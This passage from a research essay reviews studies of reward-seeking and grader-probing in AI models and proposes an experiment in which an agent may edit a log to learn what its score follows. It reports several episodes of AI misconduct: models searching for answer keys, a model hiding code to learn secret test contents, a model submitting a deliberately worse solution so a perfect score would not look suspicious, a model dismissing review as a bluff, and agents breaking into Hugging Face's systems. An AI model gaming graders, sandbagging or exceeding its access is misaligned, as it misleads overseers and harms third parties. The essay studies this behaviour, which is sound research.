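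Later safety training reduced metagaming much more on one task than on another. On an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% of responses to 58.3%. On a task that tempted the model to falsify logs, it fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misbehavior fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had started behaving well for good reasons or had just stopped writing its reasoning down. In ordinary use, metagaming seems rare. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of OpenAI's internal coding conversations and about 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT's responses.

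*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports how often two saved versions of o3 from the same training run searched for grading scripts, rubrics or answer keys. On tasks designed to bring out an interest in reward, the models did so in roughly a quarter to a third of cases, and the later version did so more often. The count includes cases where a model found a grading script while exploring for another reason and then read it, so it does not show that the models intended to cheat.

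Højmark and colleagues also collect findings about other models. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that would reveal information about a secret set of tests. This was an experiment on a grader to get information, but the information was about what the tests contained, and the model could use it even if it had no doubt that passing them was what counted.

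Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models, describe similar behavior. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a hypothetical grader would check and tailored their answers to it. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where the prompt didn't mention grading, a monitor that reads the model's internal activity found signs that the model was considering a grader without writing about it. When researchers suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, the model's behavior changed and its training reward fell, which shows that the representation had been influencing what it did. In one exploit, a version of Claude Mythos obtained the correct answers to a task without permission, then handed in a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

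*A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* tests models on tasks where the instructions point to one answer and a hint about reward points to another. The late version of o3 followed the hint more often than either the earlier version or the released model. It did so even when the hint was in an obscure programming language that it had to decode by reasoning alone. When told that people would review its reasoning whenever it followed the hint, it still sometimes followed it, and in some of these cases it reasoned that the threat was a bluff.

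### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model that opens a grading script may just be repeating a habit that was rewarded in training. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, an online essay, distinguishes such reflexes from the flexible pursuit of reward. A reflex tends to persist even after the model has learned that it no longer serves any purpose, whereas a model that pursues reward flexibly would change its behavior if it came to believe that something else was rewarded.

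Højmark and colleagues tested for this by training two copies of the same version of o3 on thousands of invented documents to change what they believed. One copy read that OpenAI's grader rewards finishing a task at all costs while the company's leadership demands honesty, and the other read the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and could finish only by breaking the promise.

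| Version of o3 | Broke the promise after reading that the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise after reading that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Before it read any documents, the late version broke the promise close to 87% of the time, so it usually behaved like a model that believes finishing is what gets rewarded. The difference between versions also appeared on a second task, about falsifying reports. The behavior depended on a belief about the grader, so a rigid reflex would not explain these results. The essay accepts that models adapt to what they think a grader wants, but still treats many of their everyday faults as reflexes.

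The documents had to give the grader and another party conflicting preferences, for a reason similar to the one in the magic box example. In earlier trials, Højmark and colleagues described only one party's preferences, and models inferred that the others wanted the same thing. A model that then did what the grader rewarded might have been trying to please its users.

The evidence comes from one training run, and the invented documents may have changed more than the models' beliefs about graders. The measure also doesn't distinguish a model that values reward for its own sake from one that pleases its grader to protect some other goal, which is what Cohen and his critics disagreed about. Most importantly for the prediction, each model's documents described what the grader wanted, so the models had little left to find out, and the researchers gave them no way to check.

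### The agents that wanted to understand their scorer

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the agents' messages and written reasoning on behalf of METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They concluded that the attack seemed to be "primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer" rather than by a desire to steal the answers.

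This conclusion rests partly on the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. Of these, 97 expressed interest in information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 expressed interest in finding a solution to the task or other agents' records of attempting it. The scorer seemed to be the main motive for about 60% of the agents, and the solutions or records for about 30%. Many had no clear idea how the attack would help and hoped to come across something useful.

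Wijk and colleagues present these figures cautiously. AI systems did the classification, the investigators had no time to check it in detail, and they thought the two leading motives were often hard to separate. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for the analysis, although some of the attacking agents ran on the same model. The model often adopted the perspective of the agents it was reading about, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them on purpose. They spent six days at OpenAI and had no access to the main model involved. They did not investigate how training had produced the behavior.

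The agents were badly mistaken about the scorer. Many had tasks that were impossible by the permitted method, and they had worked out how to produce the right answers another way. After reading a paper about the test, they believed the scorer would also check how they had reached their answers. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI used no such check, and the agents could have earned a perfect score by submitting the answers they already had.

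An agent couldn't learn this for itself by submitting an answer, because submitting ended its run. Other agents could still learn from the submission, and some agents risked their own results on experiments that might help the rest. The agents recruited for this often had little time left, which makes sense if the aim was to get information while giving up little. But several agents also wrote that they wanted to help their peers, and one agreed to end its run early with plenty of time left. The idealized agent in Cohen's argument cares only about its own reward and would have had no reason to do so.

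At least one agent weighed a test roughly as Assumption 2 describes. It considered tampering with the scorer, which could also have produced information for the other agents. It estimated that the attempt would make a difference in fewer than 5% of cases and might ruin its own result in more than 20%, and it dropped the idea. We can't tell from one example in such an enormous record how often agents reasoned this way.

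None of this tested the distal hypothesis against the proximal one, because a scorer that checks the method and a scorer that checks only the answer are both versions of the reward channel. In the magic box example, the agents were trying to work out what the camera could see, and seem to have assumed that the camera was what counted. An agent that wants a higher score can try hard to learn how its scorer works without doubting what reward is.

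### An experiment that would test the prediction

More transcripts are unlikely to settle whether a model is unsure how it is scored. Højmark and colleagues found that o3 often reasoned at length about the purpose of an evaluation and switched back and forth between explanations, so they could rarely attribute its final action to a single explanation. An experiment could instead use the model's choices as evidence, if it were designed so that a particular choice would be hard to explain unless the model was testing how it is scored.

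Suppose an agent does clerical work in a simulated office and sees a score after every round. Throughout training, the score equals the share of the work the agent has done correctly. A log file records that share, so the score also equals the number in the file, and the agent can't tell which of the two determines its score.

The researchers then give the agent *T* rounds with the same payoffs as in the camera example. Honest work earns 0.8 a round. In the first round only, the agent may change the number in the log to 0.3 while it continues to work. If it does, it receives 0.3 for that round if the score follows the log and 0.8 if the score follows the work. After that round, it must choose permanently between working and neglecting its work to keep a 1 in the log. Neglecting its work earns 1 a round if the score follows the log and 0.3 if the score follows the work.

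Writing 0.3 in the log can't raise the agent's score in the first round. An agent that only exploits flaws would have no reason to do it, and neither would one that uses Thompson sampling. An expected-reward maximizer would do it for the information. If its credence *p* that the score follows the log is below 5/7, so that it would otherwise keep working, then

expected gain from testing = *p* × [0.2 × (*T* − 1) − 0.5]

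The test loses reward only if the score follows the log, which is also the only case in which the result would change the agent's plan. The agent should therefore test whenever the run has at least four rounds, however unlikely it thinks this case is, and never when the run has three or fewer. Researchers can make this prediction without knowing what the model believes.

Researchers could then subtract a varying penalty from the agent's total score whenever it tests, whichever hypothesis is true. The table gives the shortest run, in rounds, for which testing is worthwhile.

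| Fee for testing | *p* = 50% | *p* = 10% | *p* = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 14 | 54 | 504 |
| 5 | 54 | 254 | 2,504 |

If a model begins to pay a fee of 1 when the run reaches 54 rounds, it is acting as though its credence were 10%, and it should begin to pay a fee of 5 at 254 rounds. A model that just tends to try things would probably not fit this pattern. To check, the researchers could add a second file unrelated to the score and see whether the model edits it as often as the first. They could also give some models a reliable manual that explains which number the score follows, and those models should then stop testing.

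If a model never tests its reward channel, it might be judging the value of information poorly, or it might be reluctant to alter records. The researchers could distinguish these explanations with two more versions of the experiment, one that offers the same payoffs as a plain choice with no log, and one that states that the agent may edit the log. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) compares prompts that give a model only a broad objective with prompts that tell it to explore. The same comparison here would show whether a model that doesn't test unprompted can do so when told to.

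A model might also suspect that the log is a trap. When Højmark and colleagues stated the grader's preferences in the prompt instead of teaching them through documents, some models wondered whether this was a test of their loyalty and deliberately chose against the grader. With the preferences in the prompt, the early version of o3 appeared more responsive to the grader than the late one, the opposite of the result from the documents. The researchers should therefore teach the agent in the office about its score through training rather than describe the two hypotheses in the prompt.

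The study by Højmark and colleagues comes closest to this experiment, and its method could add a direct way to vary the model's credence, which the office lacks. The model would read invented documents that left both hypotheses open but favored one or the other to different degrees. With a fee of 1, a model that had read mostly that scores come from the log should start testing in much shorter runs than one that had read mostly that they come from the work.
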